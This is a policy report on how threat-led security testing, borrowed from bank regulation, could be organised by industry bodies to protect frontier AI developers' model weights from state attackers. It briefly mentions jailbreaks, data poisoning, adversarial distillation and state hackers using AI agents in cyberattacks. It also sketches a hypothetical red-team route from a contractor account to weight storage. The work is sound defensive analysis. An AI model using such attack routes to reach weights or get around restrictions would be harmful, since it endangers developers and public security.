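# Industry-run security testing of frontier AI developers

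## What a threat-led security test is and what its organiser must do

A threat-led security test is a covert, authorised attack on an organisation's live systems, in which hired specialists (the red team) imitate the attackers most likely to target it. Large banks and other financial institutions in the United Kingdom and the European Union undergo such tests under the supervision of public authorities. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also face hackers who work for governments, and their most valuable asset is a set of files that a thief could copy. Industry-run security testing would apply the same practice to AI, but the developers would organise the tests through a body of their own. Whether this could work depends on what the organiser of a test must do.

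### Model weights and the attackers who want them

These files hold a model's weights, the numbers a trained model consists of. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains why attackers would want them. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, large amounts of data and years of accumulated improvements in method. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of that and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

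RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The lower classes cover opportunistic criminals and, at OC3, a mixed group that includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable state institutions, which can assign a dedicated team to a single target. A company has reached SL5 if it could plausibly withstand OC5 operations, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5.

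State-level attackers have the money, staff, patience and legal cover of a capable government, so they differ from criminals in more than budget. RAND identified 38 ways to reach a company's model weights and judged eight probably out of reach for the three lower classes of attacker (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for one of the top two (OC4 or OC5). These estimates rest on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much less about the top two classes than about the lower three. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that plans its defences around published incidents will therefore tend to underestimate its most dangerous attackers.

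### Model tests and company tests

In AI, "red teaming" usually means testing a model's behaviour. Testers put requests to the model and record whether it gives dangerous help, deceives its users or gets around its restrictions. A threat-led test instead examines the networks, staff and buildings of the company that holds the model.

The results of model tests and company tests are largely independent. A model that refuses every dangerous request may be stored where a stranger could read it, and its refusals offer little protection once a thief controls a copy. A company with excellent security may still have a badly behaved model. A model tester can do much of the work with an ordinary account, while a company tester needs legal permission to break in, sometimes from suppliers as well as the company. The two kinds of test overlap slightly, since a few of the routes on RAND's list start at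 the interface through which customers use a model. These routes belong in a company test because the attacker's aim is to obtain the weights.

### How finance runs a test

The Bank of England and its fellow regulators have used a threat-led testing scheme called CBEST since 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a counterpart, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. The 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describe much the same procedure, with different names for some parts. A threat-led test follows an attack from the first foothold to the final target, through people and procedures as well as machines. It goes well beyond an ordinary penetration test, which looks for technical weaknesses, often in one system at a time.

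Under TIBER-EU, the authority assigns a test manager, who approves the main documents, follows the attack week by week and can withhold recognition if there is foul play. Inside the company, a control team of a few senior employees manages the exercise and can halt it at any time. An outside threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the company and how, and the red team carries out the attack. The company's ordinary defenders, the blue team, take part without knowing it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) explains that security staff who knew of a test would be more alert than usual, which would make the result misleading.

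Preparation starts with a written notice from the authority, and then the parties choose what to test. In CBEST, the regulator names the company's important business services and the company proposes the systems that support them. In TIBER-EU, the company lists its critical functions, with ten as a sensible maximum, and the authority checks the list. The control team then sets at least one "flag" for each system, a target the red team must try to reach. For a frontier developer, the obvious flag is the storage that holds the weights, but this would not cover other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five attacker classes to research ideas, some of which can leak in a brief conversation.

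The intelligence provider next writes a report on the company as a target. Half of it covers what an outsider could learn about the company, including information the company has leaked by accident, and the other half covers the attackers with a motive to strike it, their aims and their habits. From this the provider drafts scenarios, and the control team selects at least three for the attack. TIBER-EU calls for one scenario that threatens the availability of a service, one that threatens the integrity of data and one that threatens confidentiality. At most one of the three may go beyond known attackers and explore methods expected in the future. Theft of weights is a breach of confidentiality, so a scheme for AI developers would probably use a different mix of scenarios.

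The attack runs for at least twelve weeks under TIBER-EU, on the systems the company uses every day. Real attackers may prepare for months and can ignore the law, whereas testers have a budget, a deadline and legal limits. Both central banks therefore allow "leg-ups", in which the control team gives a stuck red team information or access so that the test can move on to the next stage. The testers must record every leg-up, because the company learns less about its outer defences when the red team reaches a target with help.

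Even so, the gap stays wide for state-level attackers. RAND lists bribery and extortion among the routes to model weights, and its experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The ECB wants contracts to forbid testers from bribing, blackmailing or threatening anyone. A red team therefore cannot recruit an insider, but it can start with the access an insider would have. The Bank of England expects every CBEST assessment to consider such scenarios for both employees and suppliers. These scenarios show what an attacker could reach with a given level of access, but not how likely an attacker is to obtain that access.

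When the attack ends, the control team tells the blue team what has happened. Attackers and defenders each write a report, go through the events together step by step, then explore what else might have worked, an exercise known as purple teaming. The company draws up a repair plan that states, for each weakness, the root cause, the staff responsible for the repair, the expected completion date and the risk of not fixing it. Neither scheme has a pass mark. TIBER-EU ends with an attestation, in which the authority confirms that the test met the requirements, so a company can receive one even if the red team captured every flag.

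| Stage | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the scope and hiring providers | about 6 weeks | up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | about 10 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack plan | drafted during the intelligence phase, completed in the testing phase | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Covert attack | about 14 weeks, with planning and review | at least 12 weeks |
| Reports, replay and joint exercise | review falls within the testing phase | up to 10 weeks |
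| Repair plan | about 4 weeks | up to 8 weeks after the authority has assessed the reports |
| Follow-up of repairs | 6 to 12 months, or longer | at the supervisor's discretion |

The CBEST phases before follow-up add up to 34 weeks, but the Bank of England finds that the average project takes nine to twelve months. The length varies partly with how quickly a company can procure its providers and whether those providers are available. A TIBER-EU test that took all the time allowed but kept the attack to the minimum length would last 62 to 65 weeks, plus the time the authority spends on its assessment.

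### What EU law requires

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires selected financial institutions to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years (European Union, 2022). Each test must cover several or all of the institution's critical or important functions and take place on live systems. The supervisor can ask for more or fewer tests, depending on the institution's risks.

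In June 2025, the European Commission published a regulation with detailed rules on who must be tested and how. It covers systemically important banks, the central institutions that settle and clear securities trades, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two preceding years, and the largest trading venues and insurers. An authority can exempt an institution whose risks do not justify a test. External red teams need a manager with at least five years' experience, two further members with at least two years each, five references and professional insurance. The authority must take part in every phase of the test.

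TIBER-EU serves as a handbook for meeting the requirements of DORA and its technical standards. Only DORA and those standards are binding, and they take precedence over the framework (ECB, 2025). For the euro area's most significant banks, the ECB is itself the testing authority, according to Regulation Tomorrow, so the same institution helps write the handbook, supervises the banks and oversees their tests.

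These duties fall on financial institutions. The rules allow a test to include technology suppliers, so a bank's test might cover some systems of a frontier developer that supplies it. The test would still focus on the bank's critical functions and would cover the developer's model weights only incidentally.

### The organiser's five jobs

The organiser is the body that requires or arranges a test, sets its rules and receives its results. The procedure used in finance implies that it has five jobs: getting companies to take part, supplying intelligence, securing competent and independent testers, protecting the results, and getting weaknesses fixed. In finance, private firms do much of the work, but a public authority backs all five jobs.

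The organiser must first secure participation, because a test is unattractive in the short run. It costs money, occupies senior staff, carries some risk of damaging live systems and may produce an embarrassing report. The companies that would gain most from a test, those that suspect their defences are weak, also have the most to hide. EU law makes participation compulsory. In Britain, the regulators agree on a list of firms to test and can ask for another test after an incident, though firms may also volunteer.

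Intelligence is harder for an organiser to secure by issuing orders. Each company buys its own threat report, but the provider needs existing intelligence to build on, and governments know things about hostile states that private firms do not. Private Banker International reported that when the Bank of England launched CBEST, its official Andrew Gracie described the idea as combining the best intelligence "from government and elsewhere". The ECB recommends a general report on the threats to each country's financial sector, which the national intelligence agency may review. It also allows industry bodies to produce that report, but an industry body could not by itself supply knowledge of the state operations that governments keep secret.

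Testers must be able to imitate a serious attacker without breaking anything, and be willing to report bad news to the company that pays them. In both schemes the company hires the testers and the authority sets the standard they must meet. CBEST admits only accredited firms, which must belong to CREST, a membership body for security companies. The Bank of England also requires the company to report testers who manipulate the results, and the testers to report a company that warns its defenders, keeps a vulnerable system out of scope or presses for a more favourable report.

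A completed report shows how to break into the company, so the organiser has to control who reads it and how much detail it contains. The central banks use code names for the companies under test. Under CBEST, technical details such as server names and internal addresses must be removed from the reports before the regulator receives them, although the standard contract terms also guard against needless redaction. The regulator has to be able to judge the weakness without receiving instructions for exploiting it. Other firms benefit from anonymised reports such as the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which shares common lessons from recent tests.

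The two schemes differ most clearly in how they handle repair, or remediation. Under CBEST the regulator discusses the repair plan with the company, agrees changes, tracks progress and asks for official confirmation when each action is complete. The ECB requires the authority to approve the plan before it issues an attestation, but says only that supervisors "might follow up" afterwards, because the test is meant as a learning exercise. It also strongly encourages authorities to separate the staff who manage a test from those who supervise the company, whereas British regulatory teams include both supervisors and technical specialists. The European arrangement makes it easier for a company to be candid during the test, but the British one makes it harder to neglect the findings afterwards.

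The authority also keeps its power over a bank after a test ends. A bank that avoids part of the work, for example by narrowing the scope or neglecting repairs, will have to deal with the same supervisor again on other matters. CREST's guidance covers threat-led tests in finance both with and without a regulator. Without one, the company decides for itself whether to take part and make repairs, unless another organiser can put pressure on it.

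### Three industry-run organisers and an invented case

Three kinds of industry body could organise the tests. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a member body through which companies in an industry exchange warnings about attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, already does some of this. A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members and can discipline them, and a planned AI standards authority would follow this model. In a peer review body, experts from competing companies inspect one another's defences.

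Suppose that a frontier developer agrees to a threat-led test arranged by an industry body. The control team gives the red team a contractor's account as a leg-up, because it assumes that a patient state-level attacker could obtain one. Starting from that account, the red team finds that an intruder could reach the storage holding the weights of the company's most capable model. There is no sign that anyone has done so. To close the gap, the company would have to rebuild how its people and training systems reach that storage, which would delay a planned training run by eight weeks.

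The company's managers and the testers can disagree about the finding. The managers can point out that the red team was given the account, while a real intruder would have had to obtain one unnoticed. The testers can reply that this is a modest assumption for an attacker at the top of RAND's scale. In finance, a supervisor would hear both sides, ask for a repair plan with dates and named staff, and, in Britain, follow the work until it was finished. An industry body would have to secure the same repair from one of its own members while that member's competitors continued training their models.

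## Information-sharing bodies: the Frontier Model Forum and an AI sharing center

Six leading American AI companies already exchange security information through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The US government has also planned an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. Neither body is meant to attack its members' defences, but either could be a starting point for industry-run tests. A test organiser needs a secure channel, legal agreements between rivals and some trust, all of which a sharing body spends years building.

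### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. The same six companies were members in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director testified to the US Congress (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Other developers, including all Chinese ones, have no part in the Forum's decisions.

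The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes the Forum as a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the legal form that American trade associations use. Members' fees fund it, and an operating board of their representatives oversees the executive director. Its three mandates are to identify good practice and support standards, to advance research on safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. In the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders promised an advisory board whose members would have a range of backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the director and the operating board.

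The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The 2025 figure averages $500,000 per member. The six board members listed in the report work mainly in policy, public affairs and responsible AI, and none has a job title in corporate security. A threat-led test needs the consent of the people who run a company's networks and buildings, so the Forum would have to involve a different group of executives.

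Money would be a fairly small obstacle. If six members were each tested once every three years, the EU's minimum, there would be two tests a year. If each test took nine to twelve months, as the average CBEST project does, about two would be under way at any time. A handful of experienced test managers could oversee them, provided that the tested companies hired the red teams and intelligence providers themselves, as banks do.

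The Forum has published nothing that gives it authority to enter a member's systems or offices, grade its defences or discipline it. It does set conditions for membership. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum could treat a completed test as part of the safety record. However, its board is made up of representatives of the companies that such a rule would bind, and a company that left to avoid a test would lose little beyond access to the Forum's information and some reputation.

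### The 2025 sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that experts and lawyers from the companies had spent the previous year defining its scope and the legal protections it needed. The agreement covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise the safety, security or intended working of a frontier model. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's restrictions), adversarial inputs and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
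- Threats concern attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share information about the attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities of a model that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Only the second category clearly covers the theft of model weights. A badly protected login system at a member company might fit the first, since it could compromise the security of a model, but that category's examples concern how models behave when someone manipulates them. The third does not cover a company's defences at all. A developer could therefore contribute actively for years while sharing only the results of model tests.

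The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive. One is finding and repairing security gaps in "an organization's own systems". Another is profiling threat actors, which is also the core of the intelligence phase of a threat-led test. A developer preparing for a test could therefore use a rival's warning to look for the same weakness in its own systems. None of the nine purposes covers judging another member's security, and the words "own systems" suggest that this use is not intended.

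The Frontier Model Forum published the first public account of results in its February 2026 *Progress Update*. It reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve the security of their models and systems. It did not give the number of reports or describe any repair to a company's network, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the exchange concerned company security. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies and to build channels to governments where needed.

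In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. A competitor can do this through customer accounts, in breach of the terms of service, without access to the weights. The case shows that rivals will share evidence about a common opponent. It is weaker evidence that they would share the results of threat-led tests, because a report about abusive customers reveals little about the reporting company's own failings.

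### How a sharing center works

The Forum's channel resembles an ISAC, an arrangement older industries have used for decades. The financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, dates from 1999 and relies on membership fees. If, for example, a bank finds malicious software on an employee's laptop, its analysts record the technical traces, such as the address of the server it contacted, and send them to the center, with or without the bank's name. The center's staff check the report, compare it with others and attach a colour-coded label that limits how far recipients may share it. Other banks then search their records for the same address and block it.

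The system works because most attackers reuse their tools and servers, so what the first victim learns helps protect the next. It works less well against state-level attackers, because a team dedicated to a single target can build tools that no other victim has seen. An ISAC also can't report intruders that none of its members have detected, whereas a red team looks for openings whether or not anyone has used them.

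ISACs do not normally inspect their members. They share information such as who is attacking their members and how. Testers use this information in threat-led tests to check whether such an attack would succeed. In finance, different organisations share the information and run the tests.

### The planned AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector such as water or finance. It would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about new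 kinds of phishing, malware and flaws in AI models. It would mainly benefit organisations exposed to AI-assisted attacks, and protecting the developers' own model weights would be at most part of its job.

Progress on the center was slow. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described a "pre-decisional memo" with several options still open and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had and to make the center good enough that the industry would not build a parallel one later. They had not settled the balance between government and industry leadership. This matters for testing because a government-led center could obtain official intelligence more easily, while one led by the developers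 would probably receive more information from them.

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centers, of which IT-ISAC is one, instead of creating a new one. Meserole likewise told Congress that strengthening trusted channels would be faster and more effective than founding new institutions. IT-ISAC and the Forum both have an interest in that conclusion, but the argument has some force because companies share sensitive information with people they know. The Forum needed a year of legal work to make candid sharing possible, and a new center would also need time to earn companies' trust.

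The AI-ISAC remains a plan with no known opening date. A September guide to federal, state and private sharing initiatives by the law firm Wiley Rein, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), did not mention an AI-ISAC. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the new task force did not include CISA, and experts warned that this could hamper work with infrastructure operators. CISA belongs to the department that was supposed to lead the center, so that department's place in the administration's AI policy is uncertain.

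AI also lacks the official critical infrastructure status of the sectors around which most ISACs formed. An August 2026 report urged the government to grant that designation and make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) explained that designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services and tools. It would also give developers a clearer partner in government, although it would not by itself oblige them to accept testing.

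### The clearinghouse and two further proposals

While the AI-ISAC was still pending, the administration set up a narrower body. An executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Treasury was to work with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software flaws, confirms that the flaws are real and helps decide which to repair first.

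The White House launched the AI sharing center in July under the name Gold Eagle and announced that it had begun receiving reports (White House, 2026). The urgency came from officials' fear that attackers could use powerful new models to find weaknesses in the software of banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). AI developers and essential services were to share the flaws they found and avoid duplicating one another's searches. The White House did not name the developers taking part.

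Gold Eagle deals with flaws in widely used programs, which a supplier can fix by issuing a patch to everyone. The weakness in the invented case, where a contractor's account leads through a chain of ordinary permissions to the storage holding the weights, may involve no faulty software. Only the company can repair it, by changing how its own people and machines connect. Gold Eagle might help with one link in such a chain, but its procedure doesn't obviously cover the whole chain.

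The same executive order calls for several agencies to design a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. This process would test what an attacker could do with a model, but not whether an attacker could steal it.

In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations brought together by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a private initiative called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that members would disclose security incidents and near misses in confidence, warn affected organisations and analyse the causes together. The draft calls for independent governance so that no single supplier could control the findings. Reviews would cover human operations and suppliers as well as models, which brings SAFE closer to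 company security than most model testing is.

SAFE's sponsors want it to focus on learning, not on blame or enforcement. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, expected near misses to be the most valuable material because companies rarely publish failed attempts. A threat-led test is in effect a deliberate near miss, with a full record of what both sides did. Its results would suit such an exchange very well, but SAFE as drafted begins with incidents that have already happened and has no procedure for staging one.

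The last proposal, from *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), is an AI threat fusion center where government and industry would combine what they know about threats, including government secrets. Hersman was responding to a clash in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Hersman described a "pickup game" in which the two sides invented rules as they went, without shared facts. Several think tanks had suggested related ideas, including a federal fusion point for information on AI risks and the sharing of national security intelligence with developers. Hersman's main worry is the misuse of powerful models, especially in biology, so a fusion center would need a broader mandate before it could help protect weights.

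| Body | Position in 2026 | Main subject | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum channel | In use since 2025 | Model flaws, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Six AI companies |
| AI-ISAC | Draft memo in February, no launch date | Threats linked to AI | Homeland Security, with the balance between government and industry undecided |
| Gold Eagle | Launched in July | Software vulnerabilities | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War |
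| SAFE | Draft proposal in August | AI security incidents and near misses | Independent governance planned |
| AI threat fusion center | Proposal in July | Misuse of advanced AI | Government and industry together |

The bodies in the table handle information that others have discovered, except for Gold Eagle, which looks for flaws in software. None of them has a mandate to stage an attack on a developer's staff, networks and buildings.

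### Why companies hold back

Information sharing gives firms an incentive to free-ride, and testing would have the same weakness. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that spend money on security and can reach the same level of protection for less when they receive information from others. Sharing can therefore make every firm better off. Without some further incentive, however, each firm does best by using what the others provide and keeping its own information to itself. If every firm does this, sharing collapses and they spend too little on security overall.

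Suppose, using invented numbers, that six developers each have one useful finding. A developer that shares its finding loses 10 units in staff time and embarrassment, and saves each of the other five 4 units. If everyone shares, each developer gains 20 units from the others' findings and loses 10 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 10. A developer that stays silent while the others share keeps the full 20. Each developer is always 10 units better off staying silent, whatever the others do, but if all six stay silent, nobody gains anything.

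The Forum's small size gives it some protection against this. Six companies that meet regularly can notice who never contributes and respond by sharing less with that company. This would be harder in an ISAC with thousands of members. Some contributions also benefit the contributor directly. A developer that reports a network of copying accounts may get back evidence of the same network at another company, so the companies probably needed little persuasion to cooperate on distillation.

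Test findings are harder to share. They are expensive to produce, they expose the company that paid for them, and rivals could use some of them at no cost. If the first test reveals a weak point in a supplier's product that all six developers use, the other five can fix it without being tested themselves, so each company has a reason to let another go first. The Frontier Model Forum warns that, in its own field, the value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants fear penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage.

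However, a state that wants a frontier model may not care whose it steals, provided the model is good enough, so it can target the developer with the weakest defences. The other developers will then face a more dangerous attacker or a new competitor that paid none of their costs. Each member therefore has a selfish interest in the others' security. This gives the industry a better reason to organise tests than ordinary warnings, although the weakest company still has the most to lose if its weaknesses are exposed.

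### From sharing to testing

The closest precedent is from 2018, when the Association of Banks in Singapore, an industry association, published guidelines for red-team attack simulations at financial institutions. The guidelines show that an industry body can write a serious manual for testing company defences. But the association had the support of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. A bank that neglected its security would still have to answer to the regulator, regardless of the association's view.

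The Forum could copy the part of this that requires no power over its members. Its publications already include briefs on basic security practices and on the security of AI agents, and Meserole named penetration testing and red-teaming among the controls that matter for securing advanced AI systems. With a common handbook, members would agree in advance on details such as which systems count as weight storage, when the control team may give a leg-up and what evidence a red team must keep. They could then compare what they had learned without comparing their scores. But each member would still decide whether to start a test, what it should cover and what to do afterwards.

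Sector exercises are a second possible link between information sharing and security testing. FS-ISAC runs exercises in which staff from many financial firms respond to a fictional attack, such as one on payment systems. In AI, CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two similar events with companies, government agencies and international participants. Such exercises show who would call whom, which information would arrive late and which decisions nobody has the authority to make. They usually assume that the attacker has already got in, so an exercise on stolen weights could make participants confident in their response without fixing the weaknesses that would let someone steal the weights.

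Moving from exercises to live attacks would change the relationship between the body and its members. A sharing body works best when a company can admit a failure without consequences. An organiser of tests eventually has to tell a member, and perhaps others, that the member's repairs are inadequate. If the same staff did both jobs, members would have reason to be careful about what they reported outside the tests. The Forum could therefore damage a working information-sharing channel by adding a testing scheme that might fail.

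Separation would reduce that risk. The ECB encourages authorities to keep test managers apart from supervisors, and the electricity industry's sharing center operates inside an organisation that also enforces security rules. The Forum could place tests in a separate unit with its own staff and records, and a board that included outsiders. The unit could use the Forum's contracts and secure channels. It would still need a source of pressure on the Forum's members, which the members would have to create themselves.

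The evidence so far suggests that an information-sharing body could plausibly write a test handbook and would be useful for convening exercises, but would be poor at enforcement. In a testing scheme, it would be most useful before the attack, when it could help the red team learn which attackers to imitate.

### What developers know and what governments know

Developers have an unusually clear view of one part of state hacking because they can see what hackers ask their models to do, sometimes before the victim knows of the attack. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at several stages of cyberattacks, from studying a target to moving through its network and removing data. The evidence came largely from reports by Google and Anthropic. The think tank CNAS (2026) pointed to an attack in which the human operators only supervised,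 and which Anthropic detected through its own monitoring.

Developers also hold records of attempted attacks on their own networks. They know which employees have received suspicious job offers, which suppliers have reported a break-in and which systems strangers have probed. A rival's records could be especially useful, since an attacker who wants one company's weights is likely to want another's. An industry body could combine these records into a general threat report with better coverage than any single company's.

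This view still has large gaps. A state group can run a model on its own computers, where no developer can monitor it. It may also attack a developer without using AI in any way the developer would notice. The records overrepresent attackers who made mistakes, because a company can describe only the intrusions it has found. A red team that imitates those intrusions may therefore be imitating the less capable attackers.

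Governments can fill some of these gaps. Intelligence services can intercept communications and recruit sources, so they may learn what a foreign agency has orders to steal before it tries. They also investigate break-ins that the victims never disclose, and they may know of methods that have worked elsewhere but have not yet appeared at an AI company. RAND's interviews suggested that much of this stays secret. Hersman makes a similar point about misuse, writing that knowledge of how hostile actors seek dangerous AI capabilities remains "locked behind highly classified walls".

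A test without this knowledge can still be worthwhile. The organiser could take the eight routes on RAND's list that probably only the most capable attackers could use, and ask the red team to try as many as the law allows, without having to guess what a particular state is planning. This makes sense for a developer whose defences are weak in many places, since almost any competent attack will find something to repair.

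The lack of official intelligence matters more as defences improve. A test has time for only a few of the attack routes on RAND's list, and intelligence would help the organiser choose between a recruited contractor, a compromised supplier and an attack on the hardware in a data center. The red team would also learn how patient the attacker is and how it stays hidden, which affects whether the company's defenders have a fair chance of noticing. Without this information, the testers may spend months on a route that no state is using and omit one that several states are using.

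Intelligence also affects whether anyone acts on the test results. Managers can dismiss a scenario as the testers' invention, and an industry body that has only public reports can say little in response. If an agency confirmed that the method was in use, an expensive repair would be much easier to justify, even if the agency supplied no names or dates.

Current American arrangements do not provide this. The NSA, which collects intelligence on foreign states, helps with Gold Eagle, but Gold Eagle deals with software flaws. The AI-ISAC might have carried threat reports to developers, but it has no opening date. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. An industry scheme could ask an agency to review its general threat report, as the ECB recommends for national reports in finance, or it could hire intelligence providers whose staff have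 security clearances. Cleared staff could read more intelligence, but they might be unable to tell the managers who would have to pay for repairs why they chose a particular scenario.

### The intelligence phase of the invented case

Suppose the organiser in the invented case is a testing unit attached to the Forum. Before the attack, the unit asks the other five members what they have seen.

One rival reports that someone posing as a recruiter has approached several of its contractors. A second has closed accounts that were asking its model detailed questions about the software used to manage large computing clusters, and suspects a state group. A third found signs of an intruder in its network last year, but sends nothing because its lawyers worry that customers will find out. The remaining two have little to report. The unit combines the first two contributions into a short general report,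 unaware that the third company has withheld the most important one.

The developer's intelligence provider then studies the company from outside. It finds the names of forty contractors on a professional networking site, and the address of an internal login server that one of them accidentally left in a public code repository. It drafts four scenarios. In the first, an attacker takes over a contractor's account. In the second, an attacker tricks an engineer into installing malicious software. In the third, an employee is already working for a foreign state. The fourth starts with the firm that maintains the cooling equipment in the company's data center and can connect remotely to some of the machines.

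The control team has time for three routes. It drops the one through the cooling firm because neither the rivals' reports nor the provider's research contains any sign of such an attack. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a state group has entered two data centers in other countries through this kind of supplier. The agency learned this from a source it must protect, and it has no established channel to the Forum, so the test omits the route that the most dangerous attacker is using.

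The contractor scenario stays in the test and produces the finding about the weight storage. When the managers object that the red team was given its account as an advantage, the testers can point to the false recruiter as evidence that someone wants access to contractors, though this does not establish that a state has obtained such access at any developer. The third rival's intruder did come in through a contractor. That example would have been the testers' best reply, but they could not use it because the company had not shared it.

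A modest arrangement with the government would have changed the scenarios without revealing the source. Before the control team chose, the unit could have sent all four to the agency and asked only whether any deserved priority. A reply naming the cooling firm, without giving a reason, would have been enough to put it back on the list.

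## A self-regulatory authority modelled on FINRA

An information-sharing body can do little about a member that refuses a test or ignores the findings. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, can expel a firm and so stop it from doing business with the public. During 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, the US Treasury Secretary and three leading developers treated FINRA as a model for AI. Most of FINRA's power comes from federal law, but by September the developers were planning an authority without government oversight.

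### How FINRA works

American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. More than 3,000 firms belong to it and fund it through fees based on their income, staff and trading. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency as the key features of this kind of body. Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

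FINRA writes rules for its members and sends examiners to check that they follow them. Members must hand over records and answer questions on request, and refusal is itself an offence. When examiners find a violation, the firm can settle the case or contest it at a hearing. FINRA can then fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. A broker expelled from FINRA can no longer do business with the public, whereas a developer that left the Frontier Model Forum could keep selling its models.

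The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rules and may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. A member that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The regulated firms pay for FINRA but do not hold a majority on its board. According to Thomas, the board has 12 public governors, who have no material business ties to the industry, and 10 governors from the industry.

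The courts have made SEC oversight more important. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case on its merits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected a broader challenge by the brokerage Alpine Securities. An authority with legal powers over developers would probably have to let a government agency review its heaviest sanctions before they took effect. The review would protect the accused company, but it could leave a known weakness open for longer.

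FINRA's examiners use documents and interviews to review how brokers protect their computers, but they do not send a red team to break in. An AI authority that copied FINRA exactly could discipline its members but would still have to add the threat-led test.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a FINRA-style standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and industry would provide most of its funding. The body would set benchmarks, and any organisation with a model above their thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab".

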